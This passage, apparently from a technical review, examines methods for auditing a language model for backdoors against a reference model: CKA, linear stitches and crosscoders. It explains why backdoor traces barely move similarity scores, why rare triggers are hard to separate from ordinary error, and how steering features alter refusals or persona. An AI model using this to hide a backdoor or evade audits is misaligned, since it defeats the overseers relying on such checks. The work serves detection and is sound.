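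Herbst and colleagues defend part of the original claim. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a model's score on a general-knowledge test and its agreement with an image model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. They take this as a sign that noisy captions hid the trend. They don't address the loss of fine detail in larger sets. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation, but only under idealized conditions. It also finds that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to reach this shared representation.

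The dispute is mainly about text and images, and it matters less for an audit that compares two language models. Even in Koepke and colleagues' largest sets, pairs of models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLlama, kept a nearest-neighbour agreement of 0.35 to 0.62. An agreement of about 0.5 means that about half of each input's nearest neighbours differ between the two models. Six language models from different families also ranked the distances between descriptions of similar images almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These results are encouraging for a map between two language models, but the map could still have a substantial alignment error.

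The same experiments show that CKA can overstate how similar two models are. CKA between image and language models was 83–92% of its level between two image models. A correlation of all pairwise distances, which gives more weight to fine detail, was only 51–58% of the corresponding level. Three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA.

### Why a backdoor barely changes the score

REEF can identify a parent model because fine-tuning hardly changes CKA. For the same reason, CKA is poor at detecting anything that fine-tuning adds. The score also doesn't track the amount of training. A finance model with 5 million tokens of fine-tuning scored 0.9950, slightly less than Llemma with 700 billion tokens.

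When the reference is the suspect's exact base model, the two models' activations differ by $b + r(x)$ on text without the trigger. The clean-text trace $b$, which the Activation Difference Lens depends on, is the same for every input, so centering removes it completely from CKA, SVCCA and the Procrustes distance. Only the $r(x)$ part of the difference remains, and most of it may come from harmless training.

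The result hardly improves if some inputs contain the trigger. Suppose 1% do, and the squared length of the triggered trace $v$ is a tenth of the suspect's total variance $V$. The shift then adds

$$0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.1\,V \approx 0.001\,V,$$

or about 0.1%, to the variance. The best case for the auditor is a reference that matches the clean suspect exactly. If the trigger appears independently of the rest of the text and $v$ points in a direction along which clean activations don't vary, the formula for CKA gives

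$$\text{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + D\varepsilon^2}}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.001.$$

For $D = 100$ this is 0.99995. If $v$ instead points in a direction with typical variance, CKA is about 0.999. Both drops are smaller than the one REEF measured for a harmless finance model. With a foreign reference, roughly the same factor multiplies a score that is already far below 1, so 0.65 would become 0.64997 or 0.649. Neither debiasing nor a larger sample can recover the difference, because the true score itself changes so little.

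A theorem in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly shows that small random differences between two models' tables of distances lower CKA in proportion to the square of the differences' size. Differences a tenth as large as the overall spread of the distances lower CKA by only about 0.005.

CKA can also miss changes that affect every input. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) reports a test in which principal components were deleted from the last layer of BERT, smallest first. A change counted as detectable once the original and reduced activations scored as less similar than those of two BERT models trained from different random seeds. A simple classifier was also trained on the remaining components to judge whether sentences were positive or negative. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

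| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA, a weighted relative of SVCCA | about 55% | 75% |

PWCCA was the most sensitive, but it reacted strongly to the random seed. It gave a larger distance between layer 7 of two BERT models with different seeds than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. An auditor using it would have trouble telling a meaningful change from an ordinary difference between models. Procrustes was the best compromise in this test, though it still failed to detect the loss of most components.

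The opposite error is possible too. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) show that moving part of the data far enough can make CKA collapse even if nothing important has changed. Suppose a set $S$ containing a share $\rho$ of the inputs stays in place and all other inputs move a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the score between the original and the altered data tends to

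$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \text{mean of } S\rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}.$$

In one experiment, they drew 10,000 random points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved the second cube away from the first. The points in each cube kept their relative positions and the cubes stayed separate, yet CKA quickly fell below 0.2. This fits the calculation for the backdoor. Moving half the points by a distance of 10 adds about 30% to the variance, and $D$ is close to 1,000, so the formula with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ predicts a CKA of about 0.1. A backdoor would have to shift a large share of the inputs, or shift a few of them enormously, to lower CKA this much.

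A single extreme input can also greatly lower the score, because moving one input far away has the same effect, after centering, as moving all the others. Davari and colleagues confirmed this with one image among 10,000, although they had to move it a very long way. The extreme activations at the first token of a text could have the same effect, so an auditor should leave that position out here too. Even with that position left out, a low score would not be evidence of a backdoor.

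Someone who trains a model can also manipulate CKA. Davari and colleagues trained a small image classifier until the CKA values between its layers formed pictures when plotted, including a Christmas tree. The classifier's accuracy was originally 85.9% and stayed at or above 85.3%. Zhang and colleagues report that fine-tuning a language model to lower its CKA with its parent ruined the model. The two results are compatible, since the image experiment changed similarities within one network and involved a much simpler task. An attacker who wants a backdoored fine-tune to look like its clean parent doesn't need to manipulate the score, because most of the ordinary fine-tunes in REEF's tests already scored above 0.99.

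## Linear maps from one model's activations to another's

From a similarity score, an auditor can learn how closely two models are related, but not what the suspect's activation on a particular token would have been without a backdoor. For that, they need to predict the suspect's activations from the reference's. The simplest way to do this for vectors of different lengths is a stitch, which consists of a matrix $P$ and a constant vector $b$:

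$$T(h^{\text{ref}}) = h^{\text{ref}}P + b$$

If the reference's vectors have $d_R$ entries and the suspect's have $d_S$, then $P$ has $d_R$ rows and $d_S$ columns, and each entry of the prediction is a weighted sum of all the reference's entries. Pairing single entries of the two models' vectors would not work. When Ognev and colleagues matched each entry of one model's vectors with the most strongly correlated entry of another's, the median correlation was only 0.14.

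In the three-word example, the suspect's activations were (1, 1) for "whale", (1, −1) for "dolphin" and (−2, 0) for "tax", and the reference's were 1, 1 and −2. The best stitch is $P = (1, 0)$ with $b = 0$. It predicts (1, 0) for both animals and (−2, 0) for "tax", so the alignment error is (0, 1) for "whale", (0, −1) for "dolphin" and zero for "tax". The FVE is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, compared with a CKA of 0.95.

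### From image classifiers to language models

Lenc and Vedaldi proposed stitching in 2015 as a way to compare image networks. They joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another with a simple connecting layer, and trained only that layer. It has to be simple because a powerful layer could solve the task by itself. If the combined network is about as accurate as the second network alone, the first network's layers must have supplied the information that the second network's last layers use. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used the method on networks with the same architecture but different random seeds or training. *Model Stitching* extended it to layers of different shapes and to networks with different architectures.

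Chen and colleagues, who chose their layer pairs with SVCCA, stitched language models of different sizes within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. For a smaller model $A$ and a larger model $B$, they fitted a map up, $T_\uparrow$, and a map down, $T_\downarrow$, at the same time. The loss for one token, with each term averaged over the entries of the vector, is

$$\lVert T_\uparrow(h_A) - h_B\rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow(h_B) - h_A\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)) - h_A\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)) - h_B\rVert^2.$$

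The first two terms measure how well each map predicts the other model's activations. The last two measure how much of an activation is preserved after mapping it into the other model's space and back. Training used $\alpha = 1$ and about 200 million tokens of web text, and took less than 2% of the computation needed to train a sparse autoencoder for the smaller Pythia model.

An auditor needs only the map from the reference to the suspect, and can compute it without any training loop. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the reference's and the suspect's activations on matched tokens, one row per token and with the averages $\bar h$ subtracted, then

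$$P = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y, \qquad b = \bar h^{\text{sus}} - \bar h^{\text{ref}} P.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares. A positive $\lambda$ gives ridge regression, which keeps the entries of $P$ small so that the map fits less noise. Unfortunately, the formula for $b$ makes the alignment error average exactly zero over the fitting text, so the stitch absorbs any constant shift in the suspect, including the trace a backdoor leaves on clean text.

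The round-trip terms can't reduce the squared error on the fitting text, because least squares already minimizes it. But Chen and colleagues found that they improved the stitched models' next-token predictions. This may be because least-squares predictions vary less than the real activations. If the reference determines only half the variance along some direction, the predicted activations have only half the real variance along it, and the next layers receive input that varies less than usual. A round trip would shrink this variation twice, so the extra terms discourage the shrinkage. An auditor who only wants to subtract the prediction should leave out the round-trip terms.

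### Fitting activations or fitting the task

Bansal and colleagues trained the connecting layer on the task itself. For language models, that would mean adjusting it until the combined model predicts the next token well. Chen and colleagues avoided this because it requires computing gradients through the second half of both models. They found that squared error was a good enough substitute.

An auditor has a stronger reason to avoid training the stitch on the task. Suppose the suspect's later layers never use entry 17 of its activation. A stitch trained on the task could put 500 there without changing any prediction, and the auditor would see a large difference at entry 17 on every token. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls task training too forgiving for a related reason, since the stitch can exploit irregularities in how a model makes its decisions.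 This applies whether the stitch learns from the correct answers or from the second model's outputs.

The paper argues that matching activations directly is too strict because it ignores what the later layers do with them. An error in an entry that has no effect on the output still adds to the squared error, while a small error in an influential entry adds very little. The paper's compromise, functional latent alignment, trains the combined model to reproduce the second model's activations from the stitch up to the second-to-last layer. An auditor could use this to find which errors matter to the suspect's later layers, but would still need a direct fit for the subtraction.

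### Next-token losses after stitching

Chen and colleagues tested their maps by running a text through the first layers of one model, mapping the activations to the other model, and running that model's remaining layers. The table gives the next-token loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct next token. Lower is better, and an increase of 0.69 halves the geometric mean of that probability.

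| Smaller model A / larger model B | A alone | B alone | A → B | B → A | A → B → A | B → A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M / 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small / medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B / 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

They describe these losses as close to those of the original models and conclude that the weaker model limits the combination. This fits GPT-2, where starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one gives almost exactly the small model's own loss, but it doesn't fit the other two pairs. Starting in Gemma 2B and finishing in 9B gives a loss of 3.28, which is worse than either model alone. At that loss, the correct token gets about 40% of the probability that the 9B model would give it. The map must have lost much of the information the smaller model had computed.

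In all three pairs, mapping activations to the smaller model raised the loss less than mapping them to the larger one (0.21 versus 0.92 for Gemma). An auditor who can choose should therefore prefer a reference larger than the suspect, though three pairs of related models are weak evidence.

Mapping activations from A to B and back loses almost nothing, but this is weak evidence that the models are similar or that the stitch is good. Almost any matrix that maps a smaller space into a larger one can be undone by a second matrix, even if the two models have nothing in common, and training directly rewarded such pairs.

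### Transferring dictionaries, probes and steering vectors

A stitch can also transfer tools from one model to another. Chen and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder for the smaller model to the larger one by mapping the larger model's activation down, reconstructing it with the autoencoder, and mapping the result back up. Because both maps are affine, these steps are equivalent to a single new autoencoder for the larger model, in which each feature direction $d_i$ becomes $d_iP_\uparrow$.

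| Pair | FVE of the original on the smaller model | FVE after transfer to the larger model | Rise in next-token loss, original / transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M / 160M | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.36 / 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small / medium | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.08 / 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 2B / 9B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.85 |

For Gemma, the paper's appendix gives the unexplained variance as 0.21 for the original autoencoder on the 2B model and 0.42 for the transferred one on the 9B model. The main text reports these as "0.21 to 0.42", which can be mistaken for a range of results for transferred autoencoders. The 0.42 also combines the errors of two maps and a dictionary, so it overstates the variance a single stitch would leave unexplained. The transferred dictionaries were still a useful starting point, since training one further on Pythia 160M until it explained about 90% of the variance took 30–50% less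 computation than training from scratch.

Probes, which are linear classifiers that detect a concept such as a topic from a model's activations, transferred better. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M and applied them to the mapped activations of Pythia 160M. Across eight datasets, these probes were on average about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model itself. Probes that used only a few dictionary features as input worked poorly on programming code and on distinguishing languages, but recovered after retraining on the same features. The map had therefore preserved the information in a different form. An auditor looking for a backdoor like Kumar's, which affects code, should include code in the fitting text.

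Steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, gave the most uneven results. Chen and colleagues computed one for each of 20 European languages from the average difference between activations on that language and on English, then measured how often the model answered English prompts in that language. With vectors transferred from Gemma 2B to 9B, the larger model answered in German 83% of the time, compared with 85% for its own vector. The figures for Swedish were 31% and 79%, and for Greek 4% and 87%. For French, the transferred vector did much better than the 9B model's own (69% and 9%), so the model's own vector isn't always a good baseline. Transfer worked better overall for languages that were more common in web text.

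### What happens to rare tokens

Because the stitch is fit by squared error, a feature's influence on the fit grows with how often it is active and with the square of its strength. At equal strength, a feature that is active on one token in 100,000 has a thousandth of the influence of one that is active on one token in 100. The stitch also can't map every feature independently. A matrix with $d_R$ rows can map at most $d_R$ linearly independent directions to arbitrary outputs, and a dictionary for the same activations has many times more features than that. The outputs for those directions determine the outputs for the remaining features.

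Chen and colleagues also compared how well structural and semantic features transferred. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times with the same grammar but unrelated content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They counted features that were active in all six versions as structural, such as one for the last comma in a list, and all others as semantic, such as one for food. To judge how well a feature transferred, they multiplied its strength on each token by its effect on the score of the actual next token, and correlated this product between the two models.

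Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Many semantic features transferred well, but many others hardly transferred at all. The authors suggest that structural features are active more often, so training pushes the stitch harder to preserve them, and that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly to represent increasingly specific meanings. The sorting into structural and semantic features was noisy. The rewrites often kept words like "But", so a feature for that one word would count as structural.

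A trigger such as BadMagic would probably count as semantic, because a rewrite would replace it. It is also extremely rare, so a stitch is likely to predict the suspect's activation there badly even if the suspect has no backdoor. Attackers tend to choose rare tokens like this, and the alignment error is probably largest on them. A large difference at BadMagic would therefore mean little until the auditor has measured the difference at a few dozen other invented words. A trigger made of common punctuation or a familiar layout should be easier to detect, because the stitch can predict its harmless part more accurately, and whatever remains is more likely to come from the backdoor.

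Chen and colleagues left special tokens out of the data they used to fit the stitch. They then computed steering vectors for instructions, such as writing in capital letters, at the last token of a chat prompt, where the template's control tokens dominate. These vectors transferred much less well between the chat versions of Gemma than the language vectors had between the base versions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the stitch never learned to handle the template. An auditor who wants to compare the two models at the last template token, just before the reply, needs to fit the stitch on chats that include the template.

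### When the reference is narrower than the suspect

A stitch from a narrow reference can't reach all of a wider suspect's space. Gemma-3-1B has activations with 1,152 entries and Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048, so every prediction from the first to the second lies in a slice of at most 1,152 dimensions, whatever the fitting data. Anything in the suspect's activation outside that slice counts as difference. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the suspect's activations along their $i$-th principal component, then

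$$1 - \text{FVE} \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_{i > d_R} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

In the three-word example, the suspect's variances are in the ratio 6 to 2 and the reference has one entry, so at least 2/8 of the variance must remain unexplained. The stitch leaves exactly 2/8 unexplained, and that part is the distinction between whales and dolphins.

In real models this limit is often less severe than the widths suggest, because most of the variance lies along relatively few directions. GPT-2 medium's activations have 1,024 entries, but when Chen and colleagues mapped them to GPT-2 small's 768 and back, the loss rose by only 1.4%. They say the limit only partly explains why their autoencoders transferred poorly.

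The limit matters more for a backdoor, because a backdoor's trace need not lie along the directions with the most variance. If the trace pointed in a random direction in Qwen3's space, on average about 44% of its squared length (896 of 2,048 dimensions) would fall outside the slice, where no stitch could hide it. However, harmless specific knowledge that the suspect has and the smaller model lacks would be there too, and the auditor would have to separate the two.

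A reference at least as wide as the suspect avoids the limit. An auditor who has only a narrower reference could feed activations from two of its layers into the stitch at once, which doubles the number of rows in $P$. But the two layers hold much of the same information, so this may help little.

### Maps between model families

The models in each of Chen and colleagues' pairs had the same tokenizer and training data. Ognev and colleagues fitted linear maps between four models from different families (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3), each with about one billion parameters. They matched token positions, used 1.7 million pairs of activations and tuned the ridge penalty. The FVE on held-out text averaged 0.610 over the twelve combinations of source and target.

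At that FVE, the norm of the alignment error is typically about 62% of the norm of the suspect's mean-centered activation. That is a lot of noise in which to detect a backdoor's trace, but a stitch removes well over half the variance between unrelated models, which subtraction without a map could not do.

Part of the remaining error comes from the restriction to a linear map. Ognev and colleagues' shared feature dictionary, which isn't linear, reached an FVE of 0.726 and beat the linear map on all twelve pairs, by 0.085 to 0.179. Some of this lead comes from the dictionary using the size of the target's own activation to set the scale of its prediction. In a separate test with less data, using one fixed scale per model instead lowered the dictionary's FVE from 0.602 to 0.545. The same drop here would remove about half of the average lead.

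The restriction can also be too tight. Ognev and colleagues mapped a new model's activations into Qwen3's space, reconstructed them with the shared dictionary and mapped them back, using either an unrestricted matrix or a pure rotation. The rotation scored lower throughout. Even the unrestricted matrix preserved only 69% of the FVE that Gemma-3's own dictionary achieved on Gemma-3. Gemma-3 is narrower than Qwen3, so the rank limit can't explain this loss.

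An informal experiment by a newcomer to the field, with models of one to three billion parameters, had less encouraging results. A linear map from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B preserved most of the information a next-token classifier needed (the classifier was correct 58.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for one trained directly on the larger model). Classifiers transferred from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B recognized sports news 71% of the time and toxic text 64% of the time, but did no better than guessing on sentiment. The matrix for this pair has 3.5 million entries and was fitted to data from only 10,000 texts. The map may have overfitted, so the result is weak evidence that a well-fitted linear map would fail.

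*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* used a more flexible map, a small neural network, and tested whether a mapped activation has any effect in the target model. In the first test, retrieval, the network mapped one model's activation for a question into the target's space. The nearest of the target's own activations for 20 questions belonged to the same question in 45–50% of cases for three pairs among Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, compared with 5% by chance. The second test replaced the target's activation at the last token of a neutral prompt ("Answer:") with the mapped vector, and the target then wrote up to 25 tokens.

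If the transfer worked, the text should have been closest to the original question. For Qwen2 into Phi-3, this happened in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%), and never with a vector from the wrong question. It never happened for the two pairs with Mistral as the target, even though retrieval worked just as well for them. Changing one vector at one position is a small intervention, so these failures don't prove that the maps were bad. But picking the right question out of 20 is an easy test, and a map can pass it while missing most of the detail in an activation.

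### Does a working stitch show that two models are alike?

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that two networks can be stitched successfully without storing similar information, though researchers have often taken a successful stitch as evidence that they do. They trained one image classifier to recognize handwritten digits by shape and another to recognize only the background colour. They then fitted a stitch on images where each digit always had the same colour. The stitched model, which joined the colour model's early layers to the shape model's later layers, was more accurate than the shape model alone at all five points where they tried the stitch.

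Smith and colleagues repeated the test on coloured squares with no digit, in case the colour model had also picked up some information about shape. The stitched model got 100% of them right. The stitch still worked when they replaced the first network with random noise in ten clusters, one per digit. They also stitched together a bird-song classifier and a photograph classifier.

The stitch succeeds because, with ten classes, it only has to move each cluster to where the second network represents the corresponding digit, and a linear layer can do that for almost any ten clusters.

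*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts the result but attributes it to the standard test, which ignores the models' invariances. An invariance is a change in the input that leaves a model's answer the same. The shape classifier gives the same answer if the background turns from red to green, while the colour classifier does not. The paper proposes a form of stitching that takes invariances into account. It still concedes the original point that a stitch tested only on the data it was fitted to does not show which cues the models use.

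The objection has less force against a stitch fitted directly to activations. Random noise in ten clusters could predict the average activation for each digit, but not how one handwritten 7 differs from another, so its FVE would be low. An FVE of 0.610 across thousands of different contexts is much harder to reach by accident.

Some of the map's accuracy could come from the text rather than from what the models learned. Even a network with random weights has activations that depend on the current token, so a map from it could predict part of another model's activations. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialized network to measure how much the stitch learns by itself. An auditor can fit the same map from an untrained copy of the reference and count only the improvement over that baseline. The paper also proves that a kernel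 alignment score related to CKA bounds the task error after stitching, but this does not guarantee a small alignment error on each token.

Even a very accurate map doesn't show that the two models go on to use the information in the same way. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that switches off a later attention head by directing its attention to the first token. After transfer, the feature did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, but it also switched another head on.

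An auditor needs the stitch to predict what the suspect would do without a backdoor, even if the two models differ. The experiment with colours and shapes suggests how this could fail. The colour model had no representation of the digit 1, but the stitch learned to turn "green" into "1" because the two always occurred together in the fitting data. Suppose the suspect mentions whales whenever the topic is classical music, and the fitting text contains enough articles about composers. The clean reference also represents classical music, so the stitch can learn to turn its music direction into the suspect's music direction plus the whale trace. The stitch would then include the backdoor, so the alignment error on such articles would be small.

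The auditor can reduce this risk by fitting the stitch on one kind of text and testing it on others, or by fitting several stitches on different topics and looking for inputs where their predictions disagree. The risk is lower for a rare trigger string, because ordinary fitting text almost never contains it.

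## Crosscoders and shared feature dictionaries

A stitch gives the auditor one difference vector per token, which mixes any trace of a backdoor with everything else the map failed to predict. A crosscoder breaks the two models' activations into features, so the auditor can examine the differences one at a time. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* to describe several layers of one model with a single dictionary, then applied the same design to different models. Like a stitch, a crosscoder works on models of different widths once the auditor has matched token positions.

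### One list of features, two sets of directions

For a suspect $S$ and a reference $R$, the crosscoder computes the strength of every feature from both activations together:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W^S_{\text{enc}}\,h^S + W^R_{\text{enc}}\,h^R + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs each model's activation from the same strengths, but with a separate direction $d_i^m$ for each feature in each model $m$:

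$$\hat h^m = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^m + b^m_{\text{dec}}, \qquad m \in \{S, R\}$$

A whale feature would therefore have one direction in the suspect's space and another in the reference's, and a single strength for both. Training minimizes the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive:

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert h^m - \hat h^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\lVert d_i^S \rVert + \lVert d_i^R \rVert\big)$$

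After training, the auditor can read off how much each model relies on a feature from the lengths of its two directions. This is the relative decoder norm:

$$\mathcal{R}_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^S\rVert}{\lVert d_i^S\rVert + \lVert d_i^R\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means that only the suspect does.

The penalty adds the two lengths, which matters for model diffing. A feature with length 1 in both models gets a penalty of 2, the same as the total for two single-model features of length 1. If the penalty used $\sqrt{\lVert d_i^S\rVert^2 + \lVert d_i^R\rVert^2}$ instead, the shared feature's penalty would be only 1.41, and training would favor merging features that should stay separate. Lindsey and colleagues recommend the square-root form only when model-specific features don't matter.

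Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. The relative norms fell into three distinct groups: shared features, features exclusive to the base model and features exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, or less than 0.5% of the dictionary. Some of the base model's exclusive features represented conversations in which the assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages. The researchers admit that they picked these examples by hand and couldn't immediately interpret most of the exclusive features.

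They also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, a preliminary experiment in which they described no individual features. Jiralerspong and Bricken overlook it when they say that crosscoders had only compared base models with their fine-tunes. The experiment grouped the layers by the features they shared. One group covered the early layers of all three models and another the late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model formed their own group. An auditor who compares middle layers with a much smaller reference should therefore expect many exclusive features unrelated to any backdoor.

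### Why relative norms can mislead

The penalty can make a feature look exclusive when both models have it. Suppose a concept has length 1 in the suspect's activations and length 0.3 in the reference's, and $\lambda$ is 0.6. If the feature's strength is 1 whenever the concept is present, training chooses the length $n$ of each direction to minimize

$$(c - n)^2 + \lambda n,$$

where $c$ is the true length. The minimum is at $n = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. The suspect's direction gets length 0.7 and the reference's gets length 0, so the relative norm is 1 instead of 1/1.3 = 0.77. Minder and colleagues blamed the penalty for features of this kind in an earlier paper on base and chat models, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025).

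Jiralerspong and Bricken follow that paper in replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest features in each batch (an average of 200 per token) and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, so it doesn't push weak directions to zero. But it favors shared features, because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models while taking up only one of the 200 places, whereas an exclusive feature reduces the error for only one model. A concept exclusive to one model therefore needs a direction about 1.4 times ($\sqrt 2$) as long to reduce the total error as much as a shared concept of equal frequency.

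Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had already described the tendency of crosscoders to learn shared features in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025). The standard crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B shows the same tendency. The 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had, on average, 89% of their length in Llama (a relative norm of 0.89), and the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen still had 17% there. No feature belonged strictly to one model, so an auditor would have to choose a cutoff for treating a feature as specific to one of them.

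### Reserving features for each model

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which Jiralerspong and Bricken designed to remove this preference, divides the dictionary into three parts before training starts. In their main runs, each model has 5% of the 131,072 features to itself, and the remaining 90% are shared. A feature in Llama's part can read only Llama's activations and has no direction in Qwen's space. With $I_A$, $I_B$ and $I_S$ for the three parts, the loss is

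$$L = \Big\lVert h^A - \!\!\sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S}\!\! f_i d_i^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert h^B - \!\!\sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S}\!\! f_i d_i^B \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}},$$

summed over tokens. (Any constant vectors are left out here.) The last term, with $\alpha = 0.03$, trains features that have stopped responding to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed.

Model B's error doesn't affect the features in $I_A$, so training doesn't push them to become shared. The partition ensures that these features don't help reconstruct B, but B may still have the concepts they represent. If a model has more reserved features than concepts unique to it, the extra features will probably learn concepts that the other model also has.

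Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data whose underlying concepts they knew. They drew 2,048 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as concepts and made 2.5% of them exclusive to each of two artificial models, 102 in total. Each activation was a sum of a few active concepts plus a little noise. They passed all of model B's concepts through a random affine map to imitate the different coordinates of another architecture. They counted a concept as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

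After training on 800 million pairs, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, particularly when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably the case for real models. It also beat a variant by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, which forces some features to have the same direction in both models. All three learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC.

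The gain usually came with more false positives, which were either shared concepts placed in an exclusive part of the dictionary or features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because an auditor can check and discard a false alarm, but can't investigate a difference that the dictionary missed. This is reasonable as long as the list of exclusive features stays short enough to check. The test was also easier than a real comparison in one respect, because an exact affine map connected the two models' shared concepts, and no stitch between real models is close to exact.

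### Training on real models and checking the alignment

For each pair of real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained crosscoders on 100 million matched pairs of activations from the middle layers. They scaled the activations so that both models contributed about equally to the loss, and reduced the number of active features allowed per token from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 of 100,000 training steps. Collecting the activations took three GPUs about a day, and training each crosscoder took one GPU another day.

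The partition didn't make reconstruction worse, since the DFC reached the same FVE as the standard crosscoder. In the DFC, 5.0% of features were dead, meaning they hadn't activated for 10 million tokens, compared with 5.6% in the standard crosscoder.

A good reconstruction doesn't show that a shared feature means the same thing in both models. To test this, Jiralerspong and Bricken used persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. They found vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour in Llama without using the crosscoder. To translate a vector $v^A$ into Qwen's space, they took the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged their Qwen directions, weighted by the similarity:

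$$v^B = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A)$$

They then rescaled the result to the length of the original. No single feature would have been enough, since the highest similarity with any feature was 0.38 for the sycophantic vector, 0.35 for the evil one and 0.26 for the hallucinating one.

The translated sycophantic vector made Qwen flatter the user much as the original did in Llama, and the hallucinating vector made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama's answers nihilistic but Qwen's manipulative. The paper calls these results strong evidence of alignment. But it shows sample answers without scoring them, and three broad personas can't show whether narrow features also match. Two of the ten features behind the hallucinating vector concern formal writing and corporate or legal language, so the match may partly reflect style.

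### What the two comparisons found

To find out what an exclusive feature does, Jiralerspong and Bricken used positive and negative multiples of its direction as steering vectors.

In a comparison of Llama with Qwen, Qwen's part of the dictionary contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Unmodified Qwen declined to answer a question about 4 June 1989. Turning the feature down made it discuss the date, and turning the feature up made it answer questions about Tiananmen Square with propaganda. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to poorer countries. Turning one of them up made Qwen bring up the official position in response to "What's on your mind?"

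Llama's part contained a feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with it turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of American superiority. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers to 30 prompts for this feature and for the CCP feature. Steering changed the ratings strongly in the feature's own model and hardly at all in the other.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model. They found a CCP feature in DeepSeek and two features in GPT-OSS, one that makes it call itself ChatGPT and one that controls refusals over copyright. GPT-OSS declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich when the copyright feature was turned up, and it attempted to reproduce protected texts, but mostly made them up, when the feature was turned down. The copyright feature is the most encouraging result for an audit because the researchers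 hadn't expected it, whereas they had looked for the political features on the basis of earlier work.

These results show that two models represent something differently, not that one of them lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may well have the concept of CCP alignment without a matching direction for it. The results also don't show where a feature came from, so the method wouldn't distinguish a planted behaviour from an ordinary product of the training data.

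### The exclusivity score

With real models there is no list of truly exclusive concepts to compare against. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore test exclusivity by trying to transfer each feature to the other model with a stitch, which they fit separately from the crosscoder:

1. Map the feature's direction into the other model's space.
2. Steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the mapped one, at ten strengths, on three open prompts such as "Tell me something".
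3. Have Claude rate how similar the two models' changes in behaviour are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
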